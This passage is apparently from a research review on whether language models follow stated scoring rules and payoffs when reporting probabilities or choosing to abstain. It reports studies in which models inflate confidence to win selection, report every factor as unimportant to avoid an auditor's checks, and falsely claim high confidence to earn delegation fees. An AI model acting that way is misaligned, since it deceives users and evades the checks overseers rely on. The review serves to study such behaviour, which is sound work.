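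The quadratic rule is equivalent to a set of such decisions, one for each threshold t between 0 and 1. In each decision, a false positive costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t, so the switching point is t. Suppose a forecaster who reports r chooses the positive label at every threshold up to r. If the outcome is positive, she is wrong at every threshold above r, and the costs of 1 − t add up to (1 − r)²/2. If it is negative, she is wrong at every threshold below r, and the costs of t add up to r²/2. Doubling these totals gives the two squared errors that the quadratic rule subtracts from 1. A rational agent's report under the quadratic rule should therefore reflect the same belief as its decisions.

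GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort all reasoned before answering. On the easy tables, which had one feature or none, they made no errors that increased their loss at any of the nine thresholds. On tables with five features, errors in their reported probabilities added roughly 2% of the largest possible loss.

Some of those errors come from the task. Sun and colleagues defined the true probability by how many features were present but didn't tell the model this. A model could reasonably estimate the probability from only the past samples with exactly the same features, which gives a different frequency. When they used that frequency as the right answer, the average loss fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five.

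For GPT-5.5 at medium effort, the nine decisions always had a single switching point, and the belief they revealed stayed close to the report. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a single switching point in only 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features, and Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba, in 45% to 71%.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the mismatches arose because a model used a different probability for its decisions from the one it reported, or because it couldn't work out the best decision. They gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities it had reported, without the table of samples, and asked only for the decisions. With reasoning, its choices matched the supplied probability every time, compared with 98.4% when report and decision came from separate conversations. Without reasoning, 87.7% of its choices matched, barely more than the 87.0% for separate conversations.

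With reasoning, GPT-5.5 can use a probability and a stated set of costs to find the best choice, a skill it would need to maximise its payment. Without reasoning, it got about one decision in eight wrong even when given the probability, though Sun and colleagues add that it may not have fully accepted the probability they supplied. If a model answers without reasoning and its report doesn't change, it probably never used the formula, which is a likelier explanation than a careful best response. But the check tested decisions and never asked the model to report a supplied probability under the quadratic rule, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 applies the same skill to its reports.

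The diagnostic experiments also have no neutral condition. Every request for a probability included the quadratic formula and the advice to be honest, so the study can't show that the rule caused the accurate reports. Without a rule in the prompt, GPT-5.5 might still count 36 positives in 50 and answer 72%. Sun and colleagues did ask for probabilities without stating a rule later in the study, when they trained two much smaller models, but they never compared prompts with and without the rule.

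Because the right answers are known, the results rule out some distortions. Any report more than ten points from the truth must fall on the wrong side of at least one of the nine thresholds, and on the easy tables the reasoning models' averaged reports never did. A model that became overconfident whenever scoring was mentioned, reporting 85% when the evidence implied 70%, would have failed, as would a risk-averse maximiser that reports 59% at a belief of 70%. Smaller distortions could have gone undetected, since a model that lowered 78% to 71% would still have had a perfect record. The evidence fits a risk-neutral maximiser and a model that ignores the formula equally well.

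### What the numbers did to people

The prompt that Sun and colleagues used contains a numerical formula and an assurance that honesty pays best. Danz and colleagues gave all their participants the assurance and tested the effect of the numbers. About 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh took part in each version of their experiment. The experimenters picked either a red urn or a blue urn and told each student the chance that they had picked the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Her first task in each of ten rounds was to report that chance. She had just read it, so any other answer was a misreport.

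The students could win $8, and their chance of winning rose with their quadratic score. All of them read that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning. As they moved a slider to choose a report, one group also saw their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. A second group saw no numbers, and a third saw the first group's numbers along with a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The table shows how often the students misreported.

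| Share of reports that differed from the known chance | Numbers shown | Numbers and a calculator | No numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 41.5% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Known chance of 50% | 24.6% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| Any other known chance | 52.8% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| Any other known chance, report moved towards 50% | 28.3% | 16.9% | 5.8% |

Showing students the numbers nearly doubled the rate of misreporting, and almost all of the increase came from chances other than 50%. The misreports were off by about 17 points on average. Only 15% of the students who saw the numbers reported correctly in every round, compared with half of those who didn't.

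In a fourth version, the students began without numbers and saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. They misreported 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two. Confusion about the task is hard to square with this rise, since the students misreported less before they learned how the payment worked.

Risk aversion is a poor explanation too. Paying in chances of a prize should remove its effect, and the students' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, didn't predict who misreported. Several students explained afterwards that a report of 50% gave them a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn it was. One thought this was the best chance of making the most money, which is true only if the known chance is 50%. The safe option is easy to see, while the average takes some working out. The calculator reduced misreports,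 but they remained well above the level without numbers. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and asked people to pick from the list of paired chances, most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

Danz and colleagues conclude that a payment scheme should pass a behavioural test as well as a theoretical one, in that telling people more about the incentives should make their reports more truthful. The scheme they studied passes only the theoretical test. Every group could win the prize, so the result doesn't mean that payment itself does harm. They cite earlier studies in which people who were paid gave better reports than people who weren't.

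It is unclear whether stating the formula also pulls language models' reports towards 50%. The reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested saw the quadratic formula, and on the easy tables their reports did not shift consistently towards 50% by as much as the students' typical misreport. The models may have worked out the expected score correctly. They may also have had nothing to hedge, because the prompt offered a score but no prize. Or they may have followed the instruction to report their true probability without using the formula, which would give the same reports.

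## Do reports change when the stated payoff rewards misreporting?

Under the linear rule, a model that maximises the payment should give a different answer from one that reports honestly, but under the quadratic rule their answers should match. Suppose a model's report rose from 70% to 95% when the prompt stated the linear rule, but stayed at 70% when it stated the quadratic rule. That pattern would be hard to explain unless the model was responding to the formula.

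No paper up to October 2026 appears to tell a language model that its probabilities will be scored by a linear rule, an absolute-error penalty or any other improper rule, and then record the probabilities it reports. Someone may have tried this in a blog post or inside a company. The studies that announced a scoring rule in the prompt used the quadratic rule, and the training experiment by Turtel and colleagues used only strictly proper rules. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that attach some other reward to the report, so that a higher number earns more than an honest one.

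### A prize for selection

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems in which several models work on one task and a coordinating program uses only the most confident contributions. In their main test, six models each proposed documents in answer to a web search query and stated the probability that their proposal was relevant. The six were two copies each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are small open models from Alibaba, and two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The program selected the two proposals with the highest stated probabilities.

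Zhou and colleagues held each proposal, its supporting evidence and the model's first probability fixed, then asked the same model for a final probability under three conditions. The first mentioned no payoff. The second announced a benefit for selection, which the paper's appendix sets at 1. The third announced the same benefit plus a quadratic score with a weight of 1. With 200 queries and six models, each condition produced 1,200 reports. The table gives the results in percentage points.

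| Announced payoff | Change from the neutral condition | Average distance from the first report | Share crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 0 | 18.5 | 0.0% |
| Benefit for selection | +21.8 (95% interval 19.6 to 24.9) | 38.7 | 95.8% |
| Benefit for selection plus quadratic score | +7.0 (5.3 to 8.8) | 22.5 | 51.6% |

The last column covers only models whose first report left them out of the top two, at most four per query, and shows how many of them then reported a number high enough to get in. Only two proposals can win, so Zhou and colleagues presumably compared each new report with the other models' earlier ones.

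A sentence about selection raised the models' reports by 22 points on average, even though the models had no calculator and no training on the payoff. The rise is measured against a neutral condition, so asking twice can't explain it. This is fairly strong evidence that a stated payoff can move reported probabilities in the direction it rewards.

The crossing rates are less certain. Surprisingly, when Zhou and colleagues asked again without mentioning a payoff, none of the new reports crossed the cutoff, even though they differed from the first ones by 18.5 points on average. One explanation is that they set the cutoff from the neutral reports themselves, which would make the rate zero by construction. In that case, ordinary variation would account for some of the crossings in the other two conditions, and the 51.6% would overstate the effect of the payoff. They also don't say how many models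 were eligible to cross.

### Why the quadratic score leaves room to inflate

A strictly proper rule guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy only when the score is the forecaster's whole payoff. Suppose a model believes its proposal is 60% likely to be relevant, and a proposal must be reported above 75% to be selected for a prize. Reporting 60% gives the model its best expected score but no prize. Reporting slightly over 75% wins the prize and lowers the expected quadratic score by about 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 gap between report and belief.

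Zhou and colleagues state the general condition. If an inflation of d is enough to win selection, the prize is worth b and the score has weight w, lying pays whenever

b > w d².

With a prize of 0.04 and a weight of 1, any inflation under 0.2 is profitable if it reaches the cutoff. The model in the example should therefore inflate its report to reach a cutoff of 75%, but not one of 85%, where the penalty would be 0.0625. Raising the weight to 4 narrows the profitable range to inflation under 0.1. No weight removes the incentive for models just below the cutoff, because the penalty for a small lie is close to zero and they receive the whole prize once they reach the cutoff.

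In the experiment, however, the prize and the weight were both 1. An inflation can't exceed 1, so the prize exceeded the penalty at any distance from the cutoff. A maximiser that knew the cutoff would have crossed it every time and stopped just above it. Zhou and colleagues ran a program that did this on the same 200 queries by choosing the report with the highest expected payoff. Its reports differed from the first reports by 35.4 points on average. When the program reported on behalf of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average difference was 66.8 points, presumably because that model's first reports were well below the cutoff. Inflating by 67 points lowers the expected score by about 0.45, which is still less than the prize of 1.

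A maximiser that is unsure of the cutoff also has little reason to hold back. If every cutoff from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, a report of r wins with probability r, and the expected payoff is r − (r − q)² plus a constant. This is highest at r = q + 0.5, so the maximiser should add 50 points to its belief q, or report 100% if q is above 50%, whereas the language models added 7 points.

So the quadratic score restrained the models much more than it would have restrained a payoff maximiser, which would have gone less far above the cutoff but crossed it almost as often. The models' crossing rate fell from 95.8% to 51.6%. They may have misjudged the trade-off because they never worked it out, or the mention of a score for accuracy may have reminded them to be accurate, regardless of the formula. The result doesn't distinguish these explanations. Part of the fall from 22 points to 7 lowered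 the models' payoff, so that fall alone doesn't show that they understood the quadratic rule.

### When a tool lists what each report would earn

Zhou and colleagues then gave the models a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every allowed report. The tool didn't mark the best report, and the model still chose what to submit. Each model also saw its own first probability and its rivals' reports. The models called the tool every time.

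The experiment compared three payoffs. The first was the selection prize plus the quadratic score, as before. The second subtracted an amount equal to the prize, leaving only the quadratic score. The third, which is the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues propose, also cancelled the prize. It added a reward if a selected proposal turned out to be relevant, and a charge for the loss that a model's selection imposed on the others, measured by their reports. Under the second and third payoffs, a model that maximises its expected payoff reports its belief.

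| Payoff | Average distance from the first report | Share crossing the cutoff | Share choosing a report with the highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize plus quadratic score | 32.5 points | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| Prize cancelled, quadratic score only | 0.7 points | 2.1% | 93.7% |
| Prize cancelled, with the added reward and charge | 1.4 points | 0.8% | 86.7% |

The same models on the same queries changed their reports by 32.5 points when the stated payoffs rewarded misreporting and by no more than 1.4 points when they rewarded honesty. A model that always repeated its first number would not match the first row, and one that sounded sure whenever payoffs were mentioned would not match the other two. Only a model that follows the listed payoffs fits all three rows, at least roughly.

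The 78.3% in the first row slightly overstates how often models chose the best report when that meant misreporting. Two of the six models on each query were already in the top two, so their best report was the honest one. If those two always chose correctly, the other four did so only about two-thirds of the time.

With the prize and the quadratic score, 51.6% of eligible models crossed the cutoff without the tool and 75.3% crossed with it. Doing the calculations for the models may have made them more strategic, but the second experiment, which added the tool, also told each model what its rivals had reported, which reveals the cutoff, and limited its choice to a list of allowed reports. For the exact calculations, the list held five round values, the model's own first probability, and a value one point above and one point below each rival's report, so the model didn't have to come up with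 the winning number itself. There was no neutral condition with the tool, so we don't know how much the models would have moved with the list and no payoff. Comparisons within each experiment are sound, but the difference between the two experiments could come from any of these changes.

### Reading a payoff and working one out

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, kept the menu the same and varied only whether it showed the payoffs. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. The true value is the probability that changing that part changes the answer. An auditor can estimate it by changing the part a few times, three by default, and counting how often the answer changes. The score is minus the squared difference between the report and this estimate. This is the quadratic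 rule again, with a maximum score of zero.

The auditor can't check everything. If it picks the parts to check at random, honest reports earn the most. If it concentrates on the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid being checked by reporting that nothing is important. For a part with a true influence of 0.5, an honest report loses 0.083 on average when the auditor checks it, because three flips give only a noisy estimate. A report of 0 would lose 0.333 on average if checked, but under the second policy the auditor never checks it, so it loses nothing. The second policy therefore rewards a false report, even though the quadratic rule's formula is unchanged.

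Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 200 questions from each of four public test sets, covering school mathematics, social bias, reading and common sense. For every question, they wrote a set of complete reports for the model to choose from, including the true one, one that called every part unimportant, one that exaggerated everything, and some in between. The prompt explained the auditing policy and told the model that its objective was to maximise its expected reward. In one version, the prompt also listed the expected reward for each report and told the model to pick the report with the highest. In the other version, the model had to reason about the policy.

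Zhang and colleagues describe the models as switching almost deterministically when the menu listed the rewards. The models overwhelmingly called everything unimportant when the auditor followed their reports, and overwhelmingly chose the true report when it checked at random. Without the rewards, they adapted much less and chose the true report much less often. Zhang and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the numbers. The figures they do give, 63.1% of parts reported truthfully and 36.9% suppressed when the auditing follows the report, are for a simulated agent that calculates its best report exactly, so they don't measure how often a language model would do the same.

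The version with the rewards shown is a weak test of whether models care about payment, because they only had to follow an instruction to pick the largest number in a list. They followed it even when the largest number went with a false report, so honesty didn't override the instruction, at least for a report with no obvious victim.

The other version is closer to stating a scoring rule and nothing else. Models may have done poorly there partly because they didn't know which parts of the question influenced them, which would make the true report hard to recognise on a menu. But that can't explain why more models didn't choose the report of all zeros when the auditing followed the reports. That choice takes no knowledge of the true influences, and the prompt strongly hints at it by saying that parts rated 0 are "essentially never audited". The models that didn't choose it either missed the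 implication or were reluctant to act on it.

Zhang and colleagues also let models write their own reports over many rounds and showed them their running total after each one. Models suppressed more under the auditing policy that rewarded suppression. When Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played for 20 rounds, the gap between the two policies appeared early and stayed about the same. A model with feedback can therefore find at least some of the advantage without seeing a table. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

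### How a selection prize differs from the linear rule

A selection prize always rewards a higher number. The linear rule rewards whichever extreme is nearer, so a model that believes an event is 20% likely should report 0%. We can't infer from the 22-point rise in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues whether a model would lower a report from 20% to 0% because a formula made it profitable. A model that reacts to any competition by sounding more confident would look strategic under a selection prize. Under the linear rule, we could detect this reaction if the model raised its reports on unlikely events, where lower reports earn more.

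The advantage of exaggerating is also harder to see under the linear rule, because a model has to work out the average payment to find it. When the two highest reports are selected, a higher number obviously wins. Zhang and colleagues' weak results without the payoff table suggest that many models would miss the linear rule's advantage, particularly if they answer without reasoning first.

Exaggerating also gains less under the linear rule, where it adds at most 0.125 to the expected payment. In the test with the selection prize and the quadratic score, a model 30 points below the cutoff gained 0.91 by crossing it. A model that responds only to large gains could inflate its reports to be selected and still report honestly under the linear rule.

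I would guess from these results that, under the linear rule, a model would report 0% or 100% if the prompt listed the expected payment for each report, and would shift its report much less if the prompt gave only the formula. This is an extrapolation, but it would be easy to test.

### When the model already knows its chances

Zhou and colleagues treat a model's first stated probability as its belief, but that probability is itself a report, and often a poor one. The first reports had an average squared error of 0.414, while answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did well at 0.138, but the two Qwen models scored 0.575 and 0.528. A procedure that let the models revise their confidence together cut the average error to 0.198, so the first reports didn't reflect everything the group could work out. If a model first said 90% about an irrelevant document, a later, lower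 report might be more honest. The comparison with the neutral condition still shows that the payoff changed the reports, but the distance from the first report is a doubtful measure of dishonesty.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, avoided this problem by telling the model its true chance of success. The model played an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. It reported either high or low confidence, and the user decided whether to delegate the task or do it herself. If she delegated and the agent failed, she might trust it less next time, so a false claim of high confidence could cost the agent a later fee.

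The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and low confidence on less than 2% of the tasks it would probably complete. A model that only repeated the number in its prompt would have made neither kind of false report. Arghal and colleagues tried 100 combinations of how much the user trusted the agent and how much the agent valued the present fee over the next one. In 75 of them, the model falsely reported high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks.

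The model still bluffed less than a payoff maximiser would, doing so in 71.6% of the cases where the theory says the agent should always bluff. Arghal and colleagues also asked it what it expected to earn from each report. When the two amounts differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95.2% of the time. Its mistake was to underestimate how likely the user was to delegate after a high report. It put the chance at 67.8% on average in cases where she was certain to delegate. This suggests that the model maximised a payoff it had estimated badly, though asking it to state the payoffs may have encouraged it to act on them.

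A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the model stated its confidence as a number. The model wasn't told its chances, so Arghal and colleagues compared its reports in the game with those it gave when simply asked. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 points outside the game and 19.2 inside it. The reports also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher in correct answers than in wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. When the model reported 90% or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it. The game adds a role and a story as well as a fee, so some of the change may come from the role and story.

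This payoff is less like a scoring rule than the one Zhou and colleagues used, since the fee doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds. But the result shows that a model may give a false report even when the prompt contains the right number. The inflation in the first experiment can't come from a failure to estimate the probability.

### Choosing a cutoff when the reports are inflated

A client who knows that forecasters will inflate their reports to win approval can correct for it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows how for an agent that receives a strictly proper score and also values approval. The client can make the chance of approval rise linearly with the report. Under the quadratic score, every agent with enough room below 100% then inflates by the same amount, which the client can subtract. But this rule approves some bad agents and rejects some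 good ones. To approve exactly the agents whose belief is above some threshold, the client needs a nonlinear rule, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a rule makes honest reporting suboptimal for some agents.

The client can fix this by setting the approval threshold above the belief he cares about. Suppose he wants to approve every agent whose belief is at least 60%, and approval is worth 0.04 to an agent on the scale of the quadratic score. An agent that believes 60% would lose exactly 0.04 by reporting 80%, so he should approve reports of 80% and above. An agent that believes 65% loses only 0.0225 by reporting 80%, so it does. An agent that believes 55% would lose 0.0625, which is more than approval is worth, so it reports 55%. The client approves the right agents, but he can no longer tell a belief of 65% from one of 75%, because both agents report 80%.

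Raising the bar for approval works only if the prize is small enough. With a threshold of 60%, an agent whose belief is exactly 60% loses at most 0.16 by exaggerating, when it reports 100%. If approval is worth more than that, no bar is high enough to keep out every agent whose belief is below 60%. The prize of 1 in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues is far above this limit.

Raising the bar to allow for inflated reports also works only if the agents maximise their payoff. About half of the eligible models in that experiment didn't cross the cutoff when they had to judge the payoff for themselves. A client who raised his bar to 80% would reject a model that believed 70% and honestly reported it.

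## Do models follow stated points when they choose between answering and abstaining?

Few experimenters have stated payoffs for the probabilities a model reports, but many have stated them for a simpler choice between answering and abstaining. They give the model a question, let it answer or say "I don't know", and state how many points each result earns. The model doesn't have to report a probability, but it needs to estimate one to choose well, because answering is only worth the risk if the answer is likely enough to be right.

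Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that gives its answer a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is more than 0 when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. It is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, 90% for a penalty of 9 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. A prompt can create the same incentive without penalties by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is above t, so a reward of 0.75 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

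### From one threshold to the quadratic rule

If a model chooses between answering and abstaining at every threshold, its choices add up to the quadratic rule, as the labelling decisions in the work of Sun and colleagues do. The client only has to multiply the points at each threshold t by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers at every threshold below r and abstains at the rest, twice its total points equal the quadratic payment for reporting r as the probability that the answer is right, minus 1 point when the answer is wrong. That point doesn't depend on the report, so subtracting it doesn't change the incentives.

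The logarithmic rule puts much more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of such threshold scores.

A model that maximises the quadratic payment has to report the probability that would let it choose best between answering and abstaining at every threshold. If a model's choices hardly change when the threshold moves from 50% to 90%, its honest report under the quadratic rule is unlikely to have come from working out the payment.

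### Why researchers began to state thresholds

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because of how benchmarks grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that abstains when unsure scores below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

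"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. One proposed wording tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because mistakes lose points. The preprint gave the penalty as 2 points, which would put the threshold at 67%. Moon corrected the penalty to 3, which matches the 75% threshold, before testing the same wording.

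Kalai and colleagues later tested stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models of late 2025. They used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Moon reports that all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four would still have scored higher by always abstaining, which earns 0. The models averaged between −0.05 and −0.31 points per question at a threshold of 75%, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 90%. A wrong answer loses 9 points at the 90% threshold, so even the best model must have answered at least 11% of all the questions wrongly.

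These scores may come from models answering despite low confidence, or from models being confident in wrong answers. Only in the first case are the models ignoring the stated points.

### When the prompt states a penalty

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each. They stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal in the prompt, and told the models to score as high as possible. In one setting a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice, however confident the model was. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. In the opposite setting, where a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, they still refused some questions.

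The models did much better when there was no question to answer. Wu and colleagues offered them a pure gamble among four options, scored with the same points, and the models refused 93% to 99% of the time in the setting where refusing was always best. They could evidently work out what the points implied, but they mostly failed to apply them when they also had to solve a science question.

Splitting the work into three separate calls helped. The model answered the question in the first call, estimated its confidence in the second, and decided whether to submit the answer in the third. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so submitting has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 89%. The table gives the average score of the six models on GPQA under these points.

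| What the model received | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| No mention of points | −3.66 |
| Points stated | −3.47 |
| Points stated, with the three steps listed in one prompt | −3.43 |
| Points stated, with the three steps in separate calls | −1.31 |
| (Refusing everything) | 0 |

Stating the points recovered very little of the loss. Even with separate calls, the models made mistakes in the final step. In one sampled reply, a model with 95% confidence refused to answer because the possible penalty looked too large, although answering at that confidence would have earned 0.55 points on average.

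These models date from 2024, but newer ones did no better in a similar test. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, on school mathematics, medical questions and GPQA. The prompt set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, or no penalty as a control. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% wrongly. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 hardly changed this. With 10% wrong answers and a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything loses about 9 points per question on average.

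Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards any answer over no answer, and they went on to train models on penalties rather than only state them. But a flat abstention rate isn't necessarily irrational. A model that believes each of its answers is 99.5% likely to be right would maximise the points it expects by answering everything, even at a penalty of 100, although it would be badly overconfident.

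Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models to state their confidence. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and compared each decision to answer or abstain with the one that the model's stated confidence called for. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, ten models made the matching decision in only 12% to 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10, and it made the matching decision 19% of the time. So overconfidence can't fully explain these decisions, unless the models were much more confident than they reported.

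Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models, submitting an answer only if the stated confidence was above the threshold. All ten models scored better. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But none reached 0, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was also much too high. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

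They also found that the models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose. A payoff maximiser would have no reason to change it, because the points depended on the answer and not on the stated confidence, and a model that ignored the points wouldn't change it either. But a model that became more cautious whenever the prompt mentioned high stakes would have lowered it.

### When the prompt states the threshold itself

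A model told only the penalty has to work out the confidence threshold for answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) instead stated the threshold in the prompt. The model had to pick one of four answers, silently rate its chance of being right, and ask for help if the rating was below the threshold. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, on 1,000 questions adapted from SimpleQA. The prompt offered no points, so the experiment tests whether a model follows an instruction and provides little evidence about whether it pursues a payoff.

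GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B all abstained more as the threshold rose, and GPT-4o's remaining answers became more accurate. But the models didn't switch between abstaining and answering at the stated threshold. Kumaran and colleagues had measured each model's confidence beforehand from the probabilities of its answer tokens, corrected to match its accuracy. When the stated threshold was 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, and GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold.

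The four models departed from the instruction in different ways. If a model's choices depend equally on its confidence and the stated threshold, one extra point of confidence should make up for one extra point of threshold. DeepSeek was close to this, with one point of confidence making up for 1.05 points of threshold. The figure was 1.80 for GPT-4o and 1.49 for Qwen, so their choices depended more on their confidence than on the threshold. Gemma's was 0.66, so its choices depended more on the threshold.

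Gemma also needed a different prompt. With the GPT-4o prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. Selecting the prompt this way is reasonable for studying how a model uses confidence once it abstains at all, but it overstates how well Gemma would follow a threshold stated in an ordinary way.

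The same study has good evidence that confidence affects the choice to abstain. In Gemma, the researchers strengthened or weakened the pattern of internal activations that distinguishes confident answers from doubtful ones. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards doubt to 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence. So a model can use an internal signal of its own confidence to decide whether to abstain and still apply the wrong threshold.

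### Wording against thresholds

Moon, an independent researcher, tested whether a model that abstains more under a stated rule is following that rule. The main models were 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), three from each of four families with public training recipes: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. All are small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

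Moon asked the models short factual questions using the wording from Kalai and colleagues' later study. The instructions were to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below the threshold, with an abstention scoring as much as the threshold. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. It includes four of the eight other open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) that Moon tested as a check.

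| Model | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | No rule, with the line | 50%, with the line | 75%, with the line | 90%, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
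| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line (95% interval, 0.4 to 1.2) and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. The line raised abstention to 54% even when the prompt stated no rule. Someone who tested only the 75% threshold with the line might therefore conclude that the models were following the rule.

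Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, 35% and 10% under two paraphrases, and 9% when the prompt asked for a short reply. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and just asked them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know.

If a compliant model declines a question at a threshold of 50%, it must also decline it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes what it believes. Moon could check this condition without knowing the model's beliefs. Without the added line, between 1% and 40% of each checkpoint's decisions broke this condition over five thresholds. OLMo 3 broke it most often, at 30% to 40%. The main runs always took the most likely next token, so random variation between replies would not normally have caused these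 reversals.

With the line, the models nearly always satisfied the condition because they declined almost every question at every threshold. That would be the right policy for a model that thinks nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold. When Moon made it answer those questions, it was right on 32%, so its refusals look sensible in aggregate. But when Moon asked how likely its answers were to be right, it stated at least 90% for 93% of them. Its refusals and its stated probabilities can't both reflect the same belief, and we can see this only by comparing the two.

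The checkpoints answered only 7% to 9% of questions with the line in place. At each threshold they scored close to zero, within 0.03 of a model that always abstains. Moon compared this with a rule applied outside the model. The rule took the model's probability of replying "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct, adjusted this probability to match the model's accuracy, and gave the answer only if the result was above the threshold. It answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50% it scored clearly higher than the models did on their own. At 75% and 90% it scored about the same, because few answers were reliable enough to be worth giving.

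The outside rule had an advantage because Moon adjusted the probabilities using correct answers to questions from the same set. At a threshold of 75%, the rule did worse than always abstaining when Moon adjusted the probabilities using trivia questions and then applied the rule to questions about less famous subjects.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model may ignore a threshold because it cannot estimate how likely it is to be right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the rule. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. The test used 50 questions and stated probabilities from 20% to 95%. If the stated probability was 70%, a model that followed the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75% and 90%.

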